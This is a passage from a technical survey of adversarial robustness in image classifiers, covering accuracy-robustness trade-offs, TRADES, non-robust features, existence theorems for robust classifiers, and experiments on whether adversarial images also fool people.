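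For p = 0.95, the limit on robust accuracy is 19 times the error rate. A classifier with 96 per cent standard accuracy can have at most 76 per cent robust accuracy, and one with 99.9 per cent can have at most 1.9 per cent. At 95 per cent standard accuracy the limit is also 95 per cent, which the classifier that uses only x₁ achieves. For a given standard accuracy, the limit is lower when the strong feature is less reliable. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* gives the limit for p = 0.7 as 7e/3, where e is the error rate, so a classifier with 99 per cent standard accuracy can have at most 2.3 per cent robust accuracy.

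The conflict between accuracy and robustness disappears if p is 1, because x₁ alone then gives a perfect and robust classifier. A smaller attack budget can also remove it. With a budget of 0.01 in the example above, the attacker can only reduce the mean of the average from 0.03 to 0.02, so the averaging classifier is still right 97.7 per cent of the time, which is better than using x₁ alone.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that standard training does not find the robust classifier here, even with unlimited data. Their proof covers a support vector machine, a linear classifier, with η at least 4/√d and p at most 0.975. After standard training, the classifier has more than 99 per cent standard accuracy and less than 1 per cent robust accuracy. Adversarial training sets the weight of every weak feature to zero, so both accuracies equal p. The lower standard accuracy therefore does not mean that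 adversarial training has failed.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar loss of accuracy for linear transformers, a simplified version of the networks behind language models. Except in a special case, adversarial training with unlimited data leaves their error on unperturbed inputs a fixed amount above the lowest possible.

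### Splitting robust error in two

Accuracy and robustness can conflict even with a single feature. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) spread inputs evenly between 0 and 1 and divided them into stripes with alternating negative and positive labels. Each stripe has width ε, the attack budget, so a budget of 0.1 gives ten stripes. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on unperturbed inputs, but its robust accuracy is zero because almost every input is within 0.1 of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" is right half the time, with or without an attack, because no perturbation can change its answer.

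No classifier can have more than 50 per cent robust accuracy on this task. Each point in a negative stripe can be paired with the point ε to its right, which is in a positive stripe. The classifier is robustly right about the first point only if it labels everything within ε of it negative, including the second point, which it then gets wrong. So it can be robustly right about at most one point in each pair.

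Zhang and colleagues describe such cases by splitting a classifier's robust error into two parts:

robust error = standard error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. In the stripes example, the accurate classifier has a standard error of 0 and a boundary error of 1, while the constant classifier has a standard error of ½ and a boundary error of 0. The equation holds for any classifier on any task, so it does not by itself show that reducing one error increases the other. It is useful because it gives the designer two separate quantities to reduce.

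Counting errors directly is too hard for a training method to minimize, so Zhang and colleagues replaced each count with a smoother penalty. Their method, TRADES, looks for

min over f of E [ φ(f(x) · y) + max over x′ within ε of x of φ(f(x) · f(x′) / λ) ]

Here f(x) is a score whose sign is the predicted label, and φ is a function, such as the hinge loss max(1 − a, 0), that is large for negative numbers and small for large positive ones. The first term penalizes scores that disagree with the label. The second penalizes the classifier if an attacker can find a nearby input with a very different score, so it pushes the decision boundary away from the data.

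The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues compares the score of the attacked input with the true label, whereas TRADES compares it with the score of the original input. The TRADES comparison doesn't need labels, so designers can also use unlabelled images for it. Zhang and colleagues proved that penalties of this kind give an upper limit on how far robust error exceeds the lowest possible standard error. They also showed that the limit cannot be tightened without assumptions about the data.

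λ controls the balance between the two terms. In the stripes example, a very large λ gives the accurate classifier, and a λ close to zero gives the constant one. On CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased a network's robust accuracy from 26.5 to 50.6 per cent and lowered its standard accuracy from 91.3 to 81.7 per cent. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the same change lowered standard accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. These measurements show that this method trades standard accuracy for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they do not show that the images make the trade necessary. More recent robust models lose less standard accuracy, although *VanillaBench* still finds the losses substantial.

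### Changes that are large compared with the evidence

In both examples, the attacker can destroy real evidence about the label. In the stripes example, a step of ε can move an input to where the opposite label is always correct. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, a change of 0.06 is small compared with the random variation in a weak feature, but it is twice the 0.03 by which the label shifts that feature. After the attack, the weak features are distributed exactly as they normally are in the other class, so no classifier could recover the original label from those features alone.

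Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, argue that a change should not count as adversarial if it alters the input's true label. They doubt that image classification involves an unavoidable trade-off, because people classify images accurately and are hard to fool with small changes. They attribute the apparent trade-off to the usual definition, which keeps the original label even if the change has altered the true one. In their definition, a change counts only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, gives the same label before and after it. They prove that no trade-off exists if the reference is the most accurate rule possible.

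This result follows partly from the definition, since a classifier that copies the reference can never disagree with it. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) attributes the trade-off to requiring the same output everywhere within the budget. It makes the related proposal of requiring the classifier to match the true label probabilities at each altered input instead.

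Whether the original label should stay fixed depends on what it describes. A photograph's label describes what the picture shows, so it should change if the picture is altered to show something else. By contrast, in the attack by Biggio and colleagues, adding keywords to a malicious PDF made it look legitimate but left it malicious, so a detector that accepted it was wrong. The task of Tsipras and colleagues resembles the PDF case because the label comes first and the features are only evidence of it.

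Suggala and colleagues also found that the usual definition produces no trade-off if some most accurate rule gives the same label everywhere within ε of every input, apart from a set of inputs with probability zero. They tested this on two squares of inputs, each one unit from the line midway between them, and deliberately made the labels unreliable, so that even the best classifier was wrong 30 per cent of the time. Adversarial training reached this minimum error for every ε up to 1, so unreliable labels alone did not create a trade-off. Above 1, the error could rise. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that image classes are far enough apart to meet a condition of this kind.

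If none of the most accurate rules meets the condition, putting enough weight on the boundary error lowers standard accuracy. Bahmani (2024), in *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, extended the idea to other losses and to predicting numbers instead of labels. He showed that a trade-off must occur if every nearly optimal predictor changes sharply within the attacker's budget. He also warned against generalizing from the models that most of the theory uses, which have a simple best classifier.

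Even when classes overlap, maximizing robust accuracy does not always reduce standard accuracy. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) studied two classes that form round Gaussian clouds of equal width. They proved that the best possible robust accuracy with an ℓ2 budget of ε equals the best standard accuracy after moving each cloud's centre ε toward the other. If the classes are equally common, the best boundary is midway between the centres in both cases, so one classifier has both the highest standard accuracy and the highest robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is still lower than its standard accuracy, but giving up standard accuracy would not raise it.

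If one class is rarer, the best boundary is closer to it. Bringing the centres together makes an input weaker evidence of its class, so the best classifier relies more on which class is common, and the boundary moves further in the same direction. Dobriban and colleagues give an example in which one class makes up 20 per cent of inputs, the centres are each one standard deviation from the midpoint, and ε is half a standard deviation. By their formulas, the most accurate classifier has 88.8 per cent standard accuracy and 79.2 per cent robust accuracy, while the most robust one has 86.3 per cent standard accuracy and 81.4 per cent robust accuracy. Their theorem covers every classifier, however complex and however much data its designer has, so none can have both 88.8 per cent standard accuracy and 81.4 per cent robust accuracy.

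### How this differs from the geometric argument

The geometric theorems rely on concentration of measure and do not need features that indicate the label. The trade-off argument needs informative features that the attacker can reverse, but it works without concentration, as in the one-dimensional stripes example.

High dimension matters in the task of Tsipras and colleagues because it lets many weak features add up to strong evidence. With a million weak features instead of 10,000, η can be as small as 0.003 and averaging still gives 99.87 per cent standard accuracy. The attacker then needs to change each feature by only 0.006.

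Where the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues applies, no classifier is robust, whereas the task of Tsipras and colleagues has a robust classifier that is easy to describe but less accurate. Tsipras and colleagues object that the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues cannot explain why adversarial training makes networks so much more robust, because its limit applies to every classifier, however it was trained.

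The trade-off argument can explain that improvement if photographs contain something like the weak features, as Tsipras and colleagues suggest. They respond to the objection that people are both accurate and robust by arguing that software already beats people on some image benchmarks, possibly because it uses fragile patterns that people ignore. Even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for photographs, today's networks might get some of their accuracy from such patterns and lose it when adversarial training stops them from using the patterns.

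## The feature argument: patterns that predict but break easily

Tsipras and colleagues suggested that photographs contain something like the weak features in their task, but a theorem about an invented task could not show this. Several of the same researchers then studied real image collections in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). They argue that photographs contain non-robust features that people do not notice. Classifiers learn these features because they help with prediction, and an attacker can then change them to make the classifier err.

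On this view, adversarial examples result from ordinary training, not from a malfunction. Training rewards a classifier only for correct labels, so it does not favor ears and tails over a faint pattern that predicts the label just as well. The vulnerability comes partly from the data, which contain the faint patterns, and partly from people, who decide which changes count as small. An observer who could see the patterns would regard reversing them as a real change to the picture.

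### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. It could be the brightness of one pixel or a measure of how furry an animal looks. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and a perturbation set S, they sort features as follows:

- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ. Its value then tends to have the same sign as the label.
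- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if E[ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ. It still tends to match the label after the attacker has done the worst allowed change to each input.
- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more. The attacker can make it point to the wrong label on average.

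The task of Tsipras and colleagues contains both kinds of feature. With the numbers used earlier, the strong feature x₁ matches the label 95 per cent of the time, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can only lower that to 0.84. The average of the 10,000 weak features, scaled to variance 1, is slightly more useful at 0.95, but the same attacker can lower its usefulness to −0.95.

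Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gave a formula that explains the difference. For any linear feature, meaning a weighted sum of the input's values,

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε · (how far the feature can move per unit of budget)

One unit of perturbation budget can move x₁ by 1 and the scaled average by about 32. A single weak feature also moves by only 1, but its usefulness is just 0.03, so adding up many of them makes a predictor that is both strong and fragile.

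Goh looked for fragile but useful features in CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and frogs. He began with the main directions in which the photographs vary and found that the more fragile directions were also less useful. He could still build a feature that was both useful and fragile, for example by adding together many of the fragile directions, much as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues.

In this framework, a classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its features. Ordinary training sets the weights by usefulness alone. Adversarial training also accounts for how the attacker can change each feature, so it discourages the classifier from relying on non-robust ones.

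### Rebuilding the training images

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make a classifier more robust, even with ordinary training. Nobody has a list of these features to delete, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter:

1. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is a little over two brightness steps per value if spread evenly. The network's second-to-last layer turns each image into a list of numbers, and they treated these numbers as the features it uses.
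2. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random, whatever its class, as a starting point.
3. They altered the starting image in a thousand small steps, bringing the robust network's numbers for it as close as they could to its numbers for x.
4. They gave the result the label of x and put it in a new training set.
5. They trained a new network on this set in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images.

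Suppose x is a frog and the starting image is a ship. The starting images were random, so anything left over from the ship does not help predict the label. The procedure is approximate because it assumes that the alterations do not affect features the robust network ignores. For comparison, the researchers also rebuilt the images using an ordinary network.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
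|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy from 4.5 to 48.2 per cent at the smaller perturbation budget. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps barely lowered the 48.2 per cent figure. The results were the same when the new network had a different design from the one used to rebuild the images, so the images did not simply encode the first network's weights. Vulnerability therefore cannot be an automatic result of ordinary training or of a particular network design.

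The gain is much smaller than that from adversarial training, especially at the larger budget. Part of the reason may be that rebuilt images differ from real photographs. At a budget of 0.25, a network trained on rebuilt images had 62.5 per cent robust accuracy on rebuilt test images, but only 48.3 per cent on the originals.

The images rebuilt with an ordinary network mostly still looked like their starting images, so a person might see, for example, a ship labelled "frog". Yet a network trained on them classified 87.7 per cent of real photographs correctly, so it must have learned from patterns that people would not see.

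### Learning from images that look mislabelled

A second experiment tested whether adversarial changes themselves contain useful features. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network, then chose a wrong class for each training image and altered the image, by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 distance, until the network assigned it to that class. They relabeled the altered image with the wrong class, so a photograph of a dog could become a training example of a cat, although people would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on only these examples and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

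In the random version, they picked each image's wrong class at random. In the deterministic version, they used the next class on the list, so every dog got the label "frog". They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's photographs into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. The budget for Restricted ImageNet was 3.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
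|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, deterministic targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The networks also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs, reaching 55 per cent accuracy with random targets and 44 per cent with deterministic ones.

These results would be surprising if the attack had only exploited quirks of the first network. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, describe such a quirk as a pattern that the network weights heavily but that does not predict the label in real images. A new network could learn this pattern from the altered images, but it would then do no better than guessing on real photographs.

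In the random version, the new network could still learn from robust features. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. After random relabelling, half the images labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs, so the feature averages 0 among them. The attack then pushes all of them towards "cat", which raises the average to 0.1. The new network could learn this weak correlation and use it to classify real cats and dogs.

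The deterministic version closes the loophole by making robust features misleading. If every dog gets the label "cat", the feature is −0.9 for every image labelled "cat", even after the attack. A network that learned from it would call real dogs cats. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on deterministic targets classified 43.7 per cent of real photographs correctly and assigned only 16.2 per cent to the next class on the list. So it relied more on patterns the attack had added than on those people can see, although both predicted the labels in its training set.

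Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the experiment using an adversarially trained network to make the altered images. Small changes rarely alter such a network's answer, so images altered this way should contain few added predictive patterns. With deterministic targets, the new network assigned only 5.8 per cent of real photographs to their correct class and 65.5 per cent to the next class, because it had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels. With random targets, accuracy was 25.2 per cent, which is better than guessing and may reflect the loophole.

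Goh pointed out that a blend of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can count as a useful, non-robust feature, even though nothing in the blend is both useful and fragile. An attack would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on the results with deterministic targets would connect the useful part with the wrong class. Networks trained this way did not do so, which means blends cannot account for their accuracy. Goh and Ilyas et al. agree that a definition that excludes blends is still missing.

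Later researchers have disputed how much of the networks' accuracy comes from non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use these features from "adversarial bugs" that do not.

### Two Gaussian classes

The experiments cannot show exactly which features a network uses, so Ilyas and colleagues also studied a task simple enough to calculate. Two equally common classes form Gaussian clouds with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, which describes how much inputs vary in each direction. The learner estimates μ and Σ by finding the values that make the training data most probable. It then labels an input by the sign of

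xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ

If the coordinates vary independently, this is a weighted sum in which each coordinate's weight is its mean divided by its variance.

Suppose a classifier has two input coordinates. In class y, the first has mean 4y and standard deviation 2, and the second has mean 0.4y and standard deviation 0.2. Each mean is two standard deviations from zero, so the coordinates are equally good evidence. Their weights are 4/4 = 1 and 0.4/0.04 = 10, so the classifier computes x₁ + 10x₂, which is right 99.8 per cent of the time. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 can reduce accuracy to 23 per cent by using almost all of it on x₂.

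The best classifier is fragile because it is sensitive to steps that are large in Mahalanobis distance, and some of those steps are short in ℓ2 distance, which is what limits the attacker. Mahalanobis distance measures a step in standard deviations of the data. By that measure, moving x₂ by 0.4 is as large a step as moving x₁ by 4, but it is only a tenth as long in ℓ2 distance.

Ilyas and colleagues proved a formula for the damage. They considered an attacker who pays a cost for making larger changes, at a rate C greater than 1/σᵢ² for every coordinate, where σᵢ² is that coordinate's variance. The attack raises the loss, which here measures how improbable the input is under the learned model, by

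sum over i of [ ( Cσᵢ² / (Cσᵢ² − 1) )² − 1 ]

For a given total variance, the loss rises least when every direction has the same variance, so that the two distances differ only in scale. With C = 50, the loss rises by 3.0 in the example, but it would rise by only 0.04 if the coordinates shared the same total variance equally.

Adversarial training changes the covariance that the learner estimates. During training, the attacker pushes each input away from the centre of its class, mostly along the directions where the class is narrow. The altered inputs are therefore more spread out in those directions, and the learner gives them less weight. The estimated mean stays correct, while the estimated covariance becomes

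Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix, which stands for equal variance in every direction, and λ falls as the budget rises. The proof applies to budgets that are not too large, and it lets the attacker meet the budget on average instead of on every input. This difference disappears as the number of dimensions grows.

In the example, a budget of about 1 gives λ = 1. The estimated variance of x₂ rises about thirtyfold, from 0.04 to 1.22, while the estimated variance of x₁ rises only from 4 to 5.8. The classifier now computes roughly x₁ + 0.48x₂. Its standard accuracy falls from 99.8 to 98.2 per cent, and its accuracy under attack rises from 23 to 94 per cent. Adversarial training has made the learner treat x₂ as unreliable because it is easy to change, even though it predicts the label well. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial training as imposing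 a prior, a preference that does not come from the data.

Adversarial training also makes the classifier easier to interpret. The ordinary classifier's gradient, the direction that raises its score fastest, is 79 degrees away from the line joining the centres of the two classes. After adversarial training, the angle is 20 degrees, so following the gradient from one class leads more directly towards the other. Ilyas and colleagues proved that the largest such angle over all possible means is smaller after adversarial training. They suggest this explains why the gradients of robust image networks look more meaningful to people, as Tsipras and colleagues had observed.

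### Why adversarial examples transfer

If non-robust features belong to the data, networks trained on similar data should learn similar ones, and a change that reverses them should fool all of these networks. This would explain why the changes that Szegedy and colleagues made to fool one network also fooled another trained on different digits. In the geometric explanation of Fawzi and colleagues, a shared adversarial change exists because the classifiers agree on most images. Shared features would also explain why an attack on one network finds a change that works on the other.

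Ilyas and colleagues tested this with the deterministic training set, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50, a common image network with 50 layers. They trained networks of five designs on it and found that the designs that learned most from this set were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often after ordinary training. Test accuracy after training on the deterministic set ranged from roughly 25 to 50 per cent, and the share of attacks that transferred ranged from roughly 60 to 100 per cent. Five designs are few, and the pattern might partly reflect how similar each one is to a ResNet-50. The pattern also held when an attack counted as successful only if the second network gave the attacker's chosen label. Nakkiran (2019) examined the opposite case, adversarial examples that neither transfer nor teach a new network anything useful.

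### Whether robust networks see more as people do

If the argument is right, a robust network should also respond to patterns more like those people use, since adversarial training removes many of the patterns people cannot see. Some evidence fits this prediction. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) cites earlier findings that robust networks adapt better to new tasks and that their features can be used directly to generate images. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), images designed to control a robust network's responses also affect human behaviour and activity in monkeys' visual cortex.

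The resemblance has limits. The same paper tested four of the best robust ImageNet classifiers on images designed to expose disagreements, and found that their category boundaries still differed greatly from people's. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine robust networks matched recordings from the visual cortex of macaques no better than ordinary networks did. The robust networks resembled one another, despite their different designs.

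These results do not refute the existence of non-robust features, but they are evidence against treating robustness as a sign that a network recognises objects the way people do. Insensitivity to small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ changes is only one property of human vision, and a network can acquire it while still relying on patterns that people ignore.

### Robust classifiers remain possible

Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every classifier must be vulnerable. In their Gaussian task, the robust classifier loses some accuracy, as in the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. But they also describe a two-feature task in which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training does not find that classifier, because it also uses the second feature, which predicts the label but is fragile. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies only on the first feature, which is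 enough by itself.

So the argument suggests that classifiers are likely to be vulnerable as long as the data contain useful non-robust features and training does not discourage their use. Larger training sets and better protection against overfitting would not help, because these features also predict the labels of new images.

Engstrom and colleagues set out two further limits of the argument in reply to critics. Some adversarial examples may come from ordinary flaws, such as overfitting to a small training set. Network design matters as well as the data, since some designs might be unable to learn the non-robust features that others use.

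If a network relies on patterns that people cannot see, explaining its decisions by visible features such as ears and tails leaves out part of what determined the label. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that designers who want a robust and understandable classifier will have to build human preferences about features into its training.

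## The case that robust classifiers exist

The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives a strong guarantee of adversarial examples only for classes that are spread out, and photographs of cats need not be. Other researchers argue that if each class fills a tiny part of the space and is well separated from the others, some classifier is both accurate and robust. They cite the distances between images of different classes, and human vision, which copes with most small changes.

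### A robust classifier needs a class that takes up little room

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, first asked what must be true of the data if a robust classifier exists. In their setting, inputs lie in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, and the attacker can move an input by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε. Suppose some classifier has a robust error, meaning one minus its robust accuracy, of at most δ. Then at least one class has 1 − δ or more of its probability inside a region S with

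volume of S ≤ C · exp(−nε)

where C is the volume of everything to which the classifier gives that class's label. Such a class is localised: almost all of its probability lies in a region of exponentially small volume. (Pal and colleagues call it "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure.)

The proof has four steps.

1. The robust error is an average over the classes, so at least one class has a robust error of δ or less. Let A be the region where the classifier outputs that class.
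2. A member of the class is safe only if every point within ε of it also lies in A. The safe members therefore all lie in the core of A, the part at least ε from its edge, and the core holds at least 1 − δ of the class.
3. Extending the core by ε in every direction gives a set that still fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a classical result about how volumes grow when one shape extends another, then requires that vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ vol(core)^(1/n) + ε · vol(unit ball)^(1/n).
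4. A lies inside the unit ball, so the last term is at least ε · vol(A)^(1/n). Rearranging gives vol(core) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ · vol(A), which is at most exp(−nε) · vol(A).

Reducing a ball's radius by a tenth leaves 73 per cent of its volume in three dimensions, but less than one part in 10¹⁴⁰ in 3,072 dimensions.

This theorem is easy to overinterpret. Pal and colleagues assume that all inputs stay at least ε from the edge of the unit ball, which alone confines them to a fraction (1 − ε)ⁿ of its volume. The theorem adds that the class fills an equally small fraction of A, the region the classifier assigns to that class. In a case they mention, 95 per cent of the photographs show dogs, so a classifier that always answers "dog" has 95 per cent robust accuracy. Its region A is the whole ball, so the theorem adds nothing about dogs to what the assumption already implies.

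Localisation also explains how robust classifiers can exist without contradicting the geometric theorems. If a class fits into a fraction exp(−nε) of the space, its peak density V must be about exp(nε) or more. The theorem for the sphere gives a lower bound of roughly 1 − V · exp(−nε²/2) on the probability of an adversarial example. In 1,000 dimensions with ε = 0.1, V is at least about e¹⁰⁰ and the exponential factor is only e⁻⁵, so the bound is far below zero and does not rule out a robust classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the theorem for the cube.

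### Small regions that stay apart

Localisation is not enough for a robust classifier, because two classes could be concentrated in the same small region, so Pal and colleagues add a condition about distance. Each class must have a region that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of any class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Some classifier then has a robust error of at most δ + γ. It gives each region's label to everything within ε of that region, except where these enlarged regions overlap. The condition uses 2ε because an attacker who can move an input by up to ε can move two inputs less than 2ε apart to the same point. If the inputs belong to different classes, any label for that point is wrong for at least one of them.

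They illustrate this on the sphere, where the geometric theorem looks strongest. Class 1 lies within a distance of 0.1 from a fixed point P, and class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. In high dimensions, nearly all of a small cap's area is near its rim. Class 1's density rises towards P just fast enough to cancel this, so a member's distance from P is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.1. Because the density is unbounded at P, V is infinite and the geometric guarantee is vacuous for every budget.

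A half-space classifier that slices the sphere at distance 0.1 from P is robust here. An attacker who can move inputs by up to 0.01 can fool it on only the tenth of class 1 nearest the decision boundary and on almost none of class 2. That fraction of class 1 does not depend on the dimension.

Moving the slice to a distance of 0.8 from P makes the classifier much more robust. Nearly all of class 2 lies close to the equator relative to P, at a distance of about 1.57. In 1,000 dimensions, the new classifier withstands perturbations of up to 0.5 on all of class 1 and all but a negligible share of class 2. Concentration of measure helps the defender here because it keeps the spread-out class away from the localised one.

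A follow-up, *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024), gives a simpler example. One class fills a small cube around the point whose coordinates are all 1, and the other fills a small cube around the point whose coordinates are all −1. The sign of the sum of the coordinates separates the classes, and an attacker has to move an input by nearly √n to change that sign.

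Pal and colleagues also built a working classifier for one kind of localised data, in which each class lies close to its own low-dimensional subspace, such as a plane through the origin. Their method rebuilds an input from a small number of training images and gives it their majority label. They proved that the label stays the same throughout a flat-sided region around the input, which can extend a long way in some directions. On MNIST, they compared the method with randomized smoothing, a standard defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. Changes of length 0.4 inside these regions, on images scaled to length 1, pushed the smoothed classifier's accuracy below chance, while the new classifier kept its answers. Smoothing can guarantee robustness to larger changes in other directions. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that real data might not lie near subspaces. For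 CIFAR-10, they first converted each photograph into features computed by another network, and an attacker might be able to fool that network.

### Gaps between image classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, proves a second existence theorem, assuming only that every input is at least 2r from every input of another class. The classifier gives each input the label of the class with the nearest member. A cat image, for example, is at least 2r from every other class. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from the cats and more than r from the other classes, so its label does not change. This classifier has 100 per cent standard accuracy and 100 per cent robust accuracy for any budget below r.

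The classifier's scores are the distances to each class divided by r, so they change by at most 1 when the input moves by r. The classifier is robust because its scores change this slowly. Functions whose rate of change is bounded in this way near the data are called locally Lipschitz.

The theorem is consistent with the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved, because the classes in their task overlap. They overlap because the strong feature is unreliable and the weak features are normally distributed.

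Yang and colleagues then measured the gaps in four image collections, using ℓ∞ distance on a 0-to-1 scale. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Images | Usual budget | Smallest gap between training images of different classes | Smallest gap between a test image and a training image of another class | Half the smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
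| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

Half the gap between classes is larger than the usual perturbation budget in every row. These figures exclude three of SVHN's 73,257 images and a few from Restricted ImageNet, mostly duplicates with conflicting labels.

*Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Vock and colleagues, 2022) also found a gap of 0.212 for CIFAR-10, this time with the training and test images together. *OCCAM* (2024) reports gaps between the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, with only 4 conflicting duplicates among 40,000 images. The pattern is weaker in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021). Eight of its 13 data sets had gaps between all their classes, but two others had gaps only after more than a fifth of the examples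 were removed.

Yang and colleagues measured these gaps between collected images, but the theorem requires a gap between all images that could occur in different classes. They acknowledge that their measurements cannot establish one, but argue that close pairs from different classes must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

One check by Yang and colleagues suggests that the gaps are weaker evidence than they look. When they gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, the closest pair with different labels was still 0.125 apart, twice what the theorem needs at the usual budget. The theorem therefore guarantees that a perfect, robust classifier exists for those images too, although random labels contain no pattern to learn. Part of the reason is that ℓ∞ distance depends only on the value that differs most, and two photographs with 3,072 values each almost always differ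 a lot in at least one. The gap is larger with the real labels, as Yang and colleagues stress, but most of the CIFAR-10 gap comes from how sparsely 50,000 images fill the space.

### Human vision as a working example

People seem to recognise photographs accurately even after small changes, so human vision may itself be a robust classifier for photographs. Pal and colleagues rely on this example. If they are right about people, their first theorem implies that at least some classes of natural images are localised. Other researchers have since tried to measure this localisation.

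Early evidence supported the case that robust classifiers exist. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reported a preliminary test in which 349 online participants could still read the great majority of digits altered to fool a network. But changes designed to fool people might have a larger effect on them.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether images altered to fool classifiers also mislead people. They attacked ten networks at once, each with a first layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32 of 255 brightness steps, four times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and viewers could notice the changes. Each of 38 people saw an image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and then chose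 between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

In the session with cats and dogs, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals. Any disturbance might lower accuracy, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested the same changes flipped upside down. The flipped changes lowered accuracy less, and 22 of the 35 people did worse with the changes the right way up. In another test, neither of the labels people could choose was correct. For example, they saw an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog". People chose the attacker's label more than half the time, so the changes carried some information about the target class.

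People with unlimited time were generally not fooled. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that longer viewing may let the brain use feedback connections that make it more robust, or that people may remain vulnerable, but to changes that an attack on networks without such connections does not find. Some of the same researchers later reported that subtle changes influence people in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023).

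The strongest evidence against human robustness comes from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They showed people photographs of animals for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine categories. Each photograph had 150,528 values, and the changes to it could have an ℓ2 norm of up to 30, or about 20 brightness steps per value if spread evenly. Random changes of that size do not affect people's answers, and changes designed to fool an ordinary network mostly did not either. When Gaziv and colleagues designed the changes to fool an adversarially trained network instead, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When they chose the new category in advance, people picked it 60 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by chance. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little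 difference.

People, like Sutton and colleagues' networks, can resist random noise and still be sensitive to changes in a few directions. Those changes had to be about twice as large to affect people as to affect the adversarially trained network.

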